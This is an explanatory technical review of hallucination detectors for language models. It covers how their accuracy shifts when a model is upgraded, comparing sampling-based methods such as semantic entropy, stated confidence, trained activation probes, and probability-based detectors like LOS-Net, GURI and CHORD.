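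The same thing happens to a detector that gives each answer a probability of being wrong. Suppose its probabilities were accurate for the older model, and it gives an answer a 60% chance of being wrong. Those are odds of 1.5 to 1. The overall odds of an error have fallen from 0.3/0.7 to 0.05/0.95, so the adjusted odds are

$$1.5 \times \frac{0.05/0.95}{0.3/0.7} \approx 0.18$$

This is a probability of only 16%.

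A developer can correct for this without retraining by estimating the new model's error rate from a random sample of graded answers. If 20 of 400 were wrong, the true rate would probably be between 3% and 8%. But the correction assumes that the detector still separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before. If the upgrade mainly removed the obvious errors and the detector now catches only half of the rest, just 21% of its flags will be correct. To check this, the developer has to grade enough wrong answers to measure what share the detector catches.

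Flagging a fixed share of answers doesn't avoid the problem. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026), which studies models that describe images, sets a separate threshold for each model so that every detector flags 10% of the objects mentioned. It does this even for detectors that need no training. If 30% of the mentions were wrong, a detector that flags 10% could catch at most a third of the errors. If only 5% were wrong, at least half of its flags would be false alarms.

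Test sets can also hide the effect. Cao and colleagues balanced their final data so that half the paragraphs were hallucinations, although the models' real rates were 18% to 28%. On balanced data, 89% of the flags from the detector in the table would be correct, compared with only 67% at a hallucination rate of 20%.

### Checking answers against outside sources

A detector that compares a model's answer with an encyclopedia, a database or search results is less affected by a change of model. It needs only the text of the answer, so changes in token probabilities or in access to them don't matter. Old labels also remain more useful, because whether a passage supports a statement doesn't depend on which model wrote the statement. The user still has to run the check on every new answer and find out how often the new model is wrong. The check also fails when no source covers the question, which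 is likely for the obscure facts that models most often lack.

This independence is weaker when the checker is itself a language model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both accept is

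$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose a model accepts 10% of false claims and its checker accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept 0.5% of false claims, and the checker would miss one in twenty of the model's errors. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 for the models' text answers. At that correlation, both would accept 2.1% of false claims, and the checker would miss about one in five of the model's errors.

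Upgrades may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if both are generally accurate or come from the same developer. In the study of Colombian law, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, fewer than the best model alone.

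Choosing a checker from a different model family doesn't help much. When Gorbett and colleagues used one kind of probe to read the models' judgments, pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% compared with 9.8%). With another kind of probe, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families. The checker's accuracy on the new model's errors matters more than which company made it, and has to be measured again when the model changes.

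## How do detectors that need no training work, and does an upgrade weaken them?

Most detectors that need no training ask a model the same question several times and compare the answers. The answers should mostly agree if the model has learned the fact and differ if it is guessing. Developers can run such a detector on a new release without collecting new labels, because it uses the new model's own answers. However, an upgrade can change how much the model's wrong answers vary, and therefore how many errors the detector catches.

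### Comparing repeated answers

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) introduced one of the first detectors of this kind. The detector samples 20 more passages from the model with the same prompt, at a temperature high enough to make them differ, and checks each sentence of the original passage against them. One of its five versions uses a language model to classify whether each of the 20 passages supports the sentence, "yes" or "no". Each "no" counts as 1 and each "yes" as 0, and the sentence's score is the average. If 15 of the 20 passages fail to support a sentence stating a birthplace, its score is 0.75.

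Human annotators found errors in 73% of the sentences in 238 biographical passages by GPT-3. SelfCheckGPT detected these sentences considerably better than GPT-3's own token probabilities did. The checking requires a capable model. A smaller version of GPT-3 and the first LLaMA couldn't do it, so an upgrade may improve this part of the method.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed semantic entropy for short answers. The detector samples several answers from the model, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question.

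Suppose ten answers about a novelist's birthplace name Leeds five times, York three times and Hull twice. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the entropy is

$$-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c = -(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 1.03$$

Ten answers that name the same town give an entropy of 0, and ten that each name a different town give $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. Without grouping the answers by meaning, ten differently worded sentences would also give 2.30, even if all of them named Leeds.

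Kuhn and colleagues weight the groups by the model's probabilities. The version above only counts answers and works about as well. It comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for both entropy without grouping and a probe trained on labelled answers. The score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for models from three families with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so size alone did not weaken the detector.

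Farquhar and colleagues intend the detector only for errors they call confabulations, which change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might sometimes name the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. If a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it every time, the entropy is 0 and the detector treats the answer as reliable.

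### Rewording the question

The detector of Zhao and colleagues changes the question instead of relying on random variation in the answers. A model may stick to one wrong answer for a particular wording but give another when the wording changes. The method works as follows:

1. *Reword the question.* The model writes ten paraphrases of a factual question and discards any whose meaning has changed. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers reorder the options, and for arithmetic problems, they replace people's names.
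2. *Answer each version.* The temperature is 0, so that differences come from the wording as far as possible.
3. *Group the answers.* The model judges whether two answers are the same or contradict each other. Each answer joins a group it matches or starts a new one.
4. *Measure agreement.* Consistency is the share of the other answers that match the answer to the original question. The method also computes the entropy of the groups, as above.
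5. *Measure how unusual the wording is.* This score, called atypicality, comes from the probabilities the model gives to the words of the question itself.
6. *Combine the scores* into one estimate of whether the model knows the answer.

If the ten answers about the novelist came from the original question and nine rewordings, and the original answer was Leeds, four of the other nine would match it, giving a consistency of 4/9, or 0.44. Consistency would be the same whether the other five answers all named York or named five different towns, but entropy would be 0.69 in the first case and 1.50 in the second. Entropy therefore adds information about whether the model repeatedly gives one alternative answer or gives many different ones.

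For a question with tokens $x_1$ to $x_T$, atypicality is

$$A(q) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A question's atypicality is high when the model assigns its wording a low probability. Longer questions also tend to score higher, so the method also includes a version of the score divided by the number of tokens. With the open model Vicuna-13B, atypicality averaged 228 on questions the model got wrong and 204 on those it got right.

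### From ChatGPT to GPT-4

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on six sets of questions. They also tested a simpler detector that samples ten answers to the unchanged question and measures how much they agree. The last four columns of the table show each detector's PR-AUC divided by that of random guessing, which roughly corrects for GPT-4's lower error rate.

| Questions | Unknown to ChatGPT | Unknown to GPT-4 | Rewording, ChatGPT | Rewording, GPT-4 | Repeating, ChatGPT | Repeating, GPT-4 |
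|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaVIQ (facts) | 43% | 32% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| ComQA (facts) | 30% | 27% | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| ARC (school science) | 10% | 5% | 3.8 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 19% | 13% | 1.8 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| GSM-8K (arithmetic) | 11% | 5% | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 15% | 7% | 1.6 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 3.6 |

The rewording detector's ratio to the random score rose on all six sets, even on GSM-8K, where its PR-AUC fell from 56.3 to 36.8. This ratio can make a detector look better than it is when errors are rare, because a low random score leaves more room for improvement. But the detector's lead over random guessing, measured in points, also grew or held steady on the other five sets.

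Zhao and colleagues predicted that repeated sampling would weaken with further training, but this happened on only one of their six test sets, GSM-8K, where the method's lead fell from 41 points to 15. Even that result is weak evidence, because each test used 200 questions, and at an error rate of 5% GPT-4 would have answered only about ten incorrectly.

The main version of the method does need training, so the claim that the method suits upgraded models also needs some qualification. This version fits a classifier to the scores using 500 labelled questions from each set, with another 500 to choose the settings, and a developer would have to label new answers for each release. Rescaling the scores and adding them up avoids this, and was only 0.3 to 5.4 points worse on Vicuna and Llama 2.

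Atypicality is harder to keep using because it requires token probabilities. OpenAI didn't provide these for ChatGPT or GPT-4, so the results in the table use agreement alone. On the two open models, leaving atypicality out lowered the score in ten of 12 comparisons, by up to 12 points. Random guessing on these two models scores close to the share of questions they answered correctly, so the published figures may measure how well the detector finds right answers rather than wrong ones. Access to token probabilities has since narrowed. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Google withdrew them after Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that OpenAI cut the number of alternatives it shows for each token from 20 in GPT-4.1 to 5 in GPT-5.2.

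Checking one factual answer by rewording the question cost Zhao and colleagues about 9 cents with GPT-4, twice as much as repeating the same question. They acknowledge that the method can't detect an error that the model repeats however the question is worded.

### Errors that never vary

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much these repeated errors matter. They took a model's most likely answer to a question and sampled 15 more. If all 16 answers meant the same thing and were wrong, they counted the result as a self-consistent error.

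Semantic entropy performed near or below chance on self-consistent errors. Across four models and two sets of questions, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54 when all the wrong answers were self-consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 when they were errors that varied. Asking the model whether its answer was true worked somewhat better on self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75, and probes trained on labelled answers reached 0.75 to 0.86. Both methods still did worse on self-consistent errors than on errors that varied.

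The study also compared Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models gave far fewer wrong answers that varied when the question was repeated, but they made about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Upgrading to a larger model could therefore remove many of the errors that semantic entropy can detect while leaving most of the errors it misses.

This can lower a detector's overall score even if it works as well as before on each kind of error. With the same right answers for comparison, AUROC over all errors is the average of its values for the two kinds, weighted by how common they are. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. Suppose an older model makes 90 errors of the first kind and 10 of the second, while a newer one makes 10 of each:

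$$0.9 \times 0.88 + 0.1 \times 0.46 \approx 0.84 \qquad\qquad 0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.46 = 0.67$$

The newer model makes 80 fewer errors, but the errors that remain are harder to find by comparing its answers. Farquhar and colleagues found stable scores across model sizes, which would be consistent with this if most errors in the models they tested still varied from one answer to the next.

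A different model can help detect self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

### Uniform answers after post-training

Post-training can make a model's answers more uniform without adding any knowledge. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each question and counted how often all ten had the same meaning. This happened on 1.0% of questions for the pre-trained version of Qwen3-14B and on 28.5% for the version trained to follow instructions. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions that models might be expected to repeat.

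When all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0 whether they are right or wrong, so the AUROC of 0.5 that Liu reports on such questions follows from the definition and isn't additional evidence. A score based on token probabilities still reached 0.60 on these questions, so some of the model's uncertainty remained even though its answers no longer varied.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the training method. In one series based on Mistral-7B, the share of questions with uniform answers was zero after pre-training, 1.5% after training on example replies, and 4.0% after training on preferences between replies. For Tülu 3, which also went through preference training and then reinforcement learning, the share was only 0.5%. The share also depends on how researchers group answers. In a larger test of 790 questions, 40% had uniform answers when Liu grouped the answers by shared word pairs,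 but 79% did when a program compared their meanings more loosely.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, report a much more damaging effect. They asked the pre-trained and post-trained versions of five models about 22,000 factual questions. They counted an error as confident if the average probability of its tokens was at least 95%. Post-training multiplied these errors by 10 to 35, and in Qwen3-8B they rose from 50 to 1,768. When the researchers drew ten more answers for each confident error, the post-trained models repeated the same false name every time in 68.4% of cases. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 for the pre-trained models to 0.51 for the post-trained ones.

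The fall to 0.51 probably overstates the decline in ordinary use. The repeated sampling concentrated on confident errors, which were only about a tenth of the post-trained models' wrong answers. In the study by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy scored about 0.8 on models that had also gone through post-training. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a post-trained Llama 3 model gave the same answer all ten times for about 12% of its hallucinations. At that rate, the detector would miss many errors but still be of some use.

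The chat format also accounts for much of the increase in confident errors. When Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the same bare prompts as the pre-trained versions, confident errors fell by 47% to 83% but were still 4 to 14 times as common as before post-training. One possible reason is that chat models write wordier answers, which alone can raise the average token probability.

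The researchers attribute the rest to preference training. It rewards the model for widening the gap between the scores of a preferred reply and a rejected one, and the usual method sets no upper limit on that gap. If the preferred reply contains a fact the model hasn't learned, further training can make the model more confident without giving it better grounds for confidence. Limiting the gap in a Mistral model reduced confident errors by up to 35% compared with ordinary preference training.

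Token probabilities give conflicting results for the same family of models. Huang and colleagues found that post-training raised Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.04 to 0.40, whereas Tao and colleagues saw Qwen3's confidence improve. Tao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and asked for brief reasoning and confidence in a set format, which a pre-trained model may struggle to follow. Huang and colleagues asked for facts in free text. An upgrade may therefore improve a detector on one of these tasks and weaken it on the other.

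Computer code shows a third pattern, in which no score detected failures well. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) tested 17 scores computed during or after generation, including several based on repeated sampling. The best score for each combination of model and test had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.70, and no score was best throughout. Training models to follow instructions sometimes made them more certain of programs that failed, but did not consistently make failures easier to identify.

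One proposed remedy for uniform answers is to use the raw scores a model computes before converting them to probabilities. *Semantic Energy* (2025) argues that probabilities measure only how likely an answer is relative to its alternatives, so a wrong answer with no strong alternative looks certain. Raw scores may retain some of the information lost in the conversion, but most commercial models don't provide the access needed to read them.

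### When the model reasons first

Reasoning also tends to make a model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their weights, and drew eight answers to each problem. The study measures the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If a problem has $n$ wrong answers, and $n_a$ of them give answer $a$, this is

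$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If four of six wrong answers are "12" and the other two are "15" and "20", the chance that two wrong answers picked at random match is $(4 \times 3)/(6 \times 5) = 0.4$. With reasoning on, this chance rose in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five sets of problems. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on one set of mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on graduate-level science questions. It also rose in all nine comparisons limited to problems the model often got wrong with reasoning on and off, so the increase is not only because the problems it still gets wrong with reasoning on are harder.

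There were also fewer errors to find, as the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. As with larger models, the remaining errors were more uniform. In the smaller model, a high probability for the answer suggested that it was right when reasoning was off, but wrong when reasoning was on. A detector that used this signal would need more than a new threshold when reasoning was turned on.

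Greater agreement among wrong answers doesn't necessarily make a detector worse, because right answers may also agree more. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which tests models that take both images and text, found that reasoning made many confidence scores less reliable, but agreement between answers remained a useful signal and often became more so. The proposed explanation for the less reliable scores is that the model reaches a conclusion while reasoning, before it begins its answer, so it gives the answer's tokens high probabilities whether or not the conclusion is right. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that prompting text models to work step by step improved their answers but made their hallucinations harder to detect.

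*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement was still useful for three open reasoning models, but less useful than their stated confidence. The table gives AUROC, averaged over the models. "Both" is the simple average of agreement and stated confidence.

| Subject | Agreement, 8 answers | Stated confidence, 8 answers | Both, 2 answers |
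|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.794 | 0.814 | 0.842 |
| Science and engineering | 0.755 | 0.783 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.713 | 0.726 | 0.749 |

Using both signals with two answers worked better than using either signal alone with eight. This saves computation, because each extra answer from a reasoning model requires another long chain of reasoning. The two signals probably complement each other because a model can repeat an answer with low stated confidence, or give an answer with high stated confidence and then change it on the next attempt. However, most of the questions were multiple-choice, and two attempts at a question with four options are much more likely to agree by luck than two attempts to name a person.

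### Asking for a confidence score

Stated confidence needs neither token probabilities nor repeated answers, so a detector based on it is the easiest to carry from one release to the next. In the comparison of 80 models by Tao and colleagues, it was generally more useful in larger ones. Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters gave scores that were often close to random, while those with 14 and 32 billion did much better. Switching on reasoning also helped, and Qwen3-4B with reasoning gave confidence scores at least as good as those of GPT-4.1, a far more capable model. The comparison left out semantic entropy and similar methods because they take a lot of computation and measure uncertainty about a question instead of one particular answer, so it can't show whether stated confidence is replacing them.

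The best way to ask a model for its confidence may change with an upgrade. Hsiao asked ten commercial models to judge whether a text was faithful to its source and to state their confidence, using 2,700 examples. The plain prompt explained what the confidence scores meant. A longer one warned the model that it had been overconfident before and told it to argue for both verdicts before deciding. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of a model's accuracy on faithful texts and its accuracy on unfaithful texts.

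| | Five older models | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Change in balanced accuracy with longer prompt | −1.8 points | +0.7 points |
| Average calibration error, plain prompt | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| Average calibration error, longer prompt | 6.7% | 7.9% |

The longer prompt improved calibration in both the older and newer models, but it made the older models less accurate and the newer ones slightly more accurate. Most of the gain in calibration came from the warning. Arguing both sides barely changed calibration but lowered the older models' accuracy.

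Hsiao calls the two groups "pre-2025" and "post-2025", but the older one includes GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all came out in 2025. The groups are only about a generation apart. The newer models were hardly better calibrated with the plain prompt and slightly worse with the longer one, so the study doesn't show that their stated confidence had become more reliable. They were also judging texts they could read, which is easier to reason about than a fact they may never have learned.

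Even so, a developer who had tested the longer prompt on GPT-4.1 might have rejected it, because it lowered that model's accuracy by 2.4 points. On GPT-5.2, the same prompt reduced calibration error from 9.7% to 7.6% with no loss of accuracy.

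## Does a detector trained on one model work on the next?

A detector that compares repeated answers can run on a new release immediately. A trained detector can catch more errors, but someone has to train it, and it may work poorly once the model changes. A classifier trained on one model's internal activations is almost useless on the activations of an unrelated model. But if the developer keeps running the old model with its classifier, the pair can judge text from a different model nearly as well as before.

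### Building a probe

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, give a full example of how researchers build a probe:

1. *Collect answers.* The model writes long replies to thousands of factual prompts, on subjects such as court cases and famous people.
2. *Label them.* Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, searches the web for each name, date or citation and marks it as supported or unsupported.
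3. *Record activations.* For every token of a reply, the researchers save the list of numbers that the model computes in one of its last layers.
4. *Fit a classifier.* It learns one weight for each of these numbers, so that the weighted sum is high for false details and low for everything else.

If $h$ is the list of numbers for a token, $w$ the weights and $b$ a constant, the probability that the token belongs to a false detail is

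$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The score for a name or date is the highest score among its tokens, because often only one token is wrong, such as the last digits of a year. A stronger version of the probe also trains adapters in the layers below the classifier.

On long replies from Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87 and the version with adapters 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a form of semantic entropy. The simple probe also adds almost no computation, since it uses activations that the model computes anyway. But on short trivia answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the simple probe and semantic entropy nearly tied, at 0.92 and 0.91, and in the earlier tests by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy beat a trained probe.

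Even the better probe is far from reliable. At a threshold where it wrongly flags 10% of the correct details in Llama 3.3 70B's replies, it catches 72% of the false ones. Obeso and colleagues also used probes to stop a model mid-answer and make it say "I don't know". Reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

Labels are the expensive part of retraining a detector, and they are noisy. A human checker agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 details. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 81% of them but also marked 16% of the unchanged details as false. At those rates, if a fifth of a model's details were false, more than four in ten of the details Claude labelled false would be correct. But a new release may not need many labels, since probes with adapters reached 0.87 to 0.90 on three other models after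 training on only 2,000 labelled replies from each.

### Why a probe fits one model

Suppose a model had only two internal numbers, and these were 2 and −1 when it invented a date. A probe with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1 computes

$$1.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times (-1) - 1 = 1.5$$

which is a probability of 82%, so it flags the date. A second model could hold the same two numbers in the opposite order and, if its later layers used that order too, give exactly the same answers. The old probe would then compute

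$$1.5 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times 2 - 1 = -1.5$$

which is a probability of 18%, and miss the error. Real models have thousands of such numbers per token. Training usually starts from random values, so nothing makes two separately trained models arrange them alike.

Real models differ in more than the order of the numbers in their internal states. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared five pairs of models on 5,000 questions. For each question, they found the ten other questions with the most similar internal states in each model. Reordering the numbers would leave these ten neighbours unchanged, but the two models in a pair shared only 3% to 11% of them. That is well above the 0.2% expected by chance, so the models have something in common, but not much. Part of the difference may come from the text, because each model was processing its own answer to the question.

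### Moving the classifier to another model

In a pilot experiment, Deng and colleagues moved probes between Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Ministral 3, three open models from different developers. Each has about 8 billion parameters, and their internal states have the same length, so a probe trained on one can run on another without conversion. They drew up to 1,000 questions from each of seven tests, which cover facts, conversation, mathematics, programming and the use of software tools, and trained three kinds of probe on a fifth of each model's answers. All three kinds worked well on the model they were trained on but performed near chance on the other two.

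A larger experiment used eight models from three families, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained each probe on two families and tested it on the third. Four kinds of probe had average AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.52, where 0.50 is chance, so training on several models was not enough to make an ordinary probe work on a new family.

These probes had learned something about errors. When the researchers kept the model the same and tested on a benchmark missing from the training data, the same four kinds of probe scored 0.64 to 0.68. The two experiments used different training data, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the change in activations caused most of the drop in scores. In tests by Wang and colleagues, moving an adapter between two checkpoints from a single training run worked much better.

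### Letting the old model read the new model's answers

Obeso and colleagues got a seemingly opposite result. They trained probes with adapters for five models from four families, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and tested each probe on replies by the other four. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value when a probe checked replies by the model it was trained on.

The two studies tested different kinds of transfer. The pilot by Deng and colleagues applied a classifier trained on Llama's activations to Qwen's activations, in which the same position can mean something else. In the study by Obeso and colleagues, Llama read a reply that Qwen had written, and the classifier still used Llama's activations, as it had in training.

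A probe used in this way detects only how the old model processes the claim, not the new model's own uncertainty. This makes it an outside judge, much like the general predictor of Xiao and colleagues. How much the old model knows should then matter a great deal, and the results fit this. Probes on larger models did better on every model's replies, and every probe did better on replies from smaller models than on those from larger ones. The larger models' probes also had more trainable weights, which may explain some of their advantage.

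*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports similar results for short trivia answers. It compared detectors built on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and on Gemma 3 12B. The size of the detector's model seemed to matter more than whether that model had written the answer, and small detectors generally did worse on answers from stronger models.

When an old model is used to judge a new release, the old model is usually the weaker of the two. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small model may lack the knowledge to confirm a true statement by a larger one. The old model could therefore wrongly flag the facts that the new release has learned. The outside predictor in the contrast-set tests had the same weakness when its underlying model lacked the relevant facts.

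A developer could instead use a larger open model as the judge, but would have to run it over every answer. The judge needs only the new model's text, so in principle it would work on a closed commercial model whose activations outsiders can't see. However, Obeso and colleagues tested this approach only on replies from open models.

### Reusing old answers, or labelling new ones automatically

A developer can also discard the old probe but keep the labelled answers. The developer runs the old model's replies through the new model and trains a new probe on the resulting activations. The labels remain valid because whether a statement is false doesn't depend on which model wrote it. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for Mistral Small 24B on replies by Llama 3.1 8B, and its AUROC was within 0.02 of the AUROC of a probe trained on Mistral's own replies. They also trained their main probes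 for the two Llama models on replies pooled from all five models.

Older experiments were less encouraging. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection*, present MIND, a method that makes new training data for each model without human labels. It works as follows:

1. A program takes a Wikipedia article and cuts it off just before a randomly chosen name, date or similar item.
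2. The model continues the text to the end of the sentence, and the program records its activations.
3. If the continuation begins with the missing item, the program labels it correct. If the item appears nowhere in the continuation, the program labels it a hallucination.
4. A small neural network learns to predict these labels from the activations for the last token in the final layer.

Suppose an article says that a novelist was born in Leeds, and the program cuts it off after "born in". The program correctly labels the continuation "York" a hallucination, but it gives the same label to "1951, the youngest of four children", even if that is true. A newer model may also have memorised more of Wikipedia, which would leave the program with fewer errors to learn from.

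The rough labels were still useful. Su and colleagues had people check sentences written by six open models. MIND's scores correlated with the human labels at 0.43 to 0.52, depending on the model, compared with 0.31 to 0.41 for the best of four versions of SelfCheckGPT. On Llama 2 7B Chat, MIND added about 3% to the time taken to write a reply, while that version of SelfCheckGPT took ten times as long as the reply itself. MIND's accuracy on further automatic labels rose from 69% with 1,024 automatic training examples to 72% with 4,096, and did not improve with 5,120.

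The researchers then replaced each model's own text with text from other models. The table gives the correlation with human labels for sentences.

| Source of training text | Probe for Llama 2 7B Chat | Probe for OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 7B before post-training | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | – | 0.33 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.24 | – |
| MPT-7B | 0.27 | 0.22 |

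The chat version of Llama 2 7B is the earlier version after post-training, so the pair resembles a model and its upgrade. A probe for the chat version worked better when trained on the earlier version's text than on text from unrelated models, but clearly worse than when trained on the chat version's own text. The earlier version's text may have helped because it is better training material in general, rather than because the two versions are related. It was also the best substitute for text from OPT-6.7B, an unrelated model.

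It isn't clear why reuse reduced performance so much here and so little for Mistral. Obeso and colleagues checked facts on the web, whereas MIND's labels depend on whether a model continued an article in the expected way. Obeso and colleagues also trained adapters, which can change how the model processes the text it reads, and they report only one swap. Generating MIND's labels takes little more than running the new model, so a developer has no strong reason to reuse the old ones. Web-checked labels take more work to produce, so reusing them is more attractive.

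### Detectors that use only output probabilities

Token probabilities are on the same scale in every model, so a detector that uses only the probabilities of output tokens avoids the problem of mismatched activations. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) built such a detector, LOS-Net, in *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis*. For each token of an answer, it takes the highest probabilities in descending order, along with the probability and rank of the token the model chose. This gives it more information than the chosen token's probability alone, because a token with a probability of 0.5 may have one rival that also has 0.5, or fifty rivals with 0.01 each.

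LOS-Net worked well on the models that supplied its training data. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, its AUROC was about 0.73 for both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Simple scores, such as the average token probability, reached at most 0.63 for Mistral and 0.67 for Llama.

Without further training, LOS-Net did better than guessing on another model but no better than the simple scores, so a developer who already has the new model's probabilities would gain nothing from the old detector. After brief further training on the new model's labelled answers, LOS-Net beat the best simple score in 15 of 18 cases, and it beat a fresh network given the same brief training in 16 of 18. This saves little computing time, because the further training took less than a minute and full training from scratch typically took less than an hour. The developer still needs labelled answers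 from the new model.

In *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026) argue that LOS-Net discards useful information by ignoring which tokens have the probabilities. If a model divides its probability between "big" and "small", the claim itself is in doubt, whereas a split between "big" and "huge" affects only the wording. LOS-Net can't distinguish these cases when the probabilities are the same. Their detector, GURI, gives each token, or piece of a word, a fixed random code that is the same for every model. It then combines the codes of the ten most likely tokens with their probabilities.

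The GURI detector was transferred between Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 3 8B without further training. Across three question sets, this gave 18 transfers in which the model changed but the question set stayed the same. GURI beat a transferred LOS-Net in 17 of them, with an average lead of 11 to 14 points depending on the question set. It also beat the new model's simple confidence score in 17, while LOS-Net did so in seven. In five transfers, GURI beat a LOS-Net trained on the new model.

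The simple confidence score was probably easy to beat because the researchers made the open models write exactly 100 tokens for every question, even after the answer was complete, and computed confidence from all 100. On TriviaQA, this score had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.67. A similar score in the study by Obeso and colleagues reached 0.81 and 0.90 on trivia answers from two other models. The extra text also affects the labels, because an answer counted as correct if the right string appeared anywhere in the 100 tokens.

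When the model and the questions both changed, GURI on average no longer beat the new model's simple confidence score. Transfers to or from the third question set, in which the model answers from a supplied passage, averaged an AUROC of 0.51. They averaged only 0.53 even when the model stayed the same, so changing the task was enough to make the detector fail.

That pattern raises a doubt about the 17 successes. The random codes carry no meaning, so GURI has to learn from its training answers which candidate tokens tend to accompany errors. Suppose models often get questions about years wrong in one question set. Digits among the candidates would then be a warning sign for any model, regardless of which years that model gets right. Because such signs reflect how hard a question is, GURI could use them to work across models and still fail on a new set of questions. A contrast set like those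 of Wang and colleagues would show how much GURI relies on these signs, but the study has no such test.

GURI also needs access to the candidate tokens. GPT-4.1 provides them, and a version of GURI trained on GPT-4.1's answers had an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for LOS-Net. GPT-6 Astra doesn't provide token probabilities, so neither detector can run on it.

### Relations between activations

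Deng and colleagues designed CHORD to use activations without relying on what each position means. In the example with two internal numbers, swapping their order changes what the probe computes but not the distance between the model's states for two tokens. A detector based on relations between states, such as this distance, might therefore work on a model it wasn't trained on.

The researchers first tried fixed formulas on five pairs of models. A classifier that used the raw activations had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.52 on the model it wasn't trained on. One that weighted each token's activations by its distance from the other tokens scored 0.62 to 0.67, and one that combined relations across tokens, layers and parts of each state scored 0.69 to 0.73. Semantic entropy, which needs no training, scored higher than all three, at about 0.75.

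CHORD learns which relations matter. It pads the states of different models to a common length and divides them into blocks. A neural network then compares every pair of blocks by similarity, distance and position. During training, CHORD repeatedly sets aside one of the source models, treats it as new, and favours changes that also help on that model.

In the test on unseen model families, CHORD had an average AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.72 for InterrogateLLM, the best of the detectors that need no training. CHORD came first in all 56 combinations of model and benchmark. Without the step that sets a model aside, its average AUROC fell to 0.73, so most of its lead depends on that step, which requires several source models. The lead was smallest on programming problems, where CHORD scored 0.73 and InterrogateLLM 0.69.

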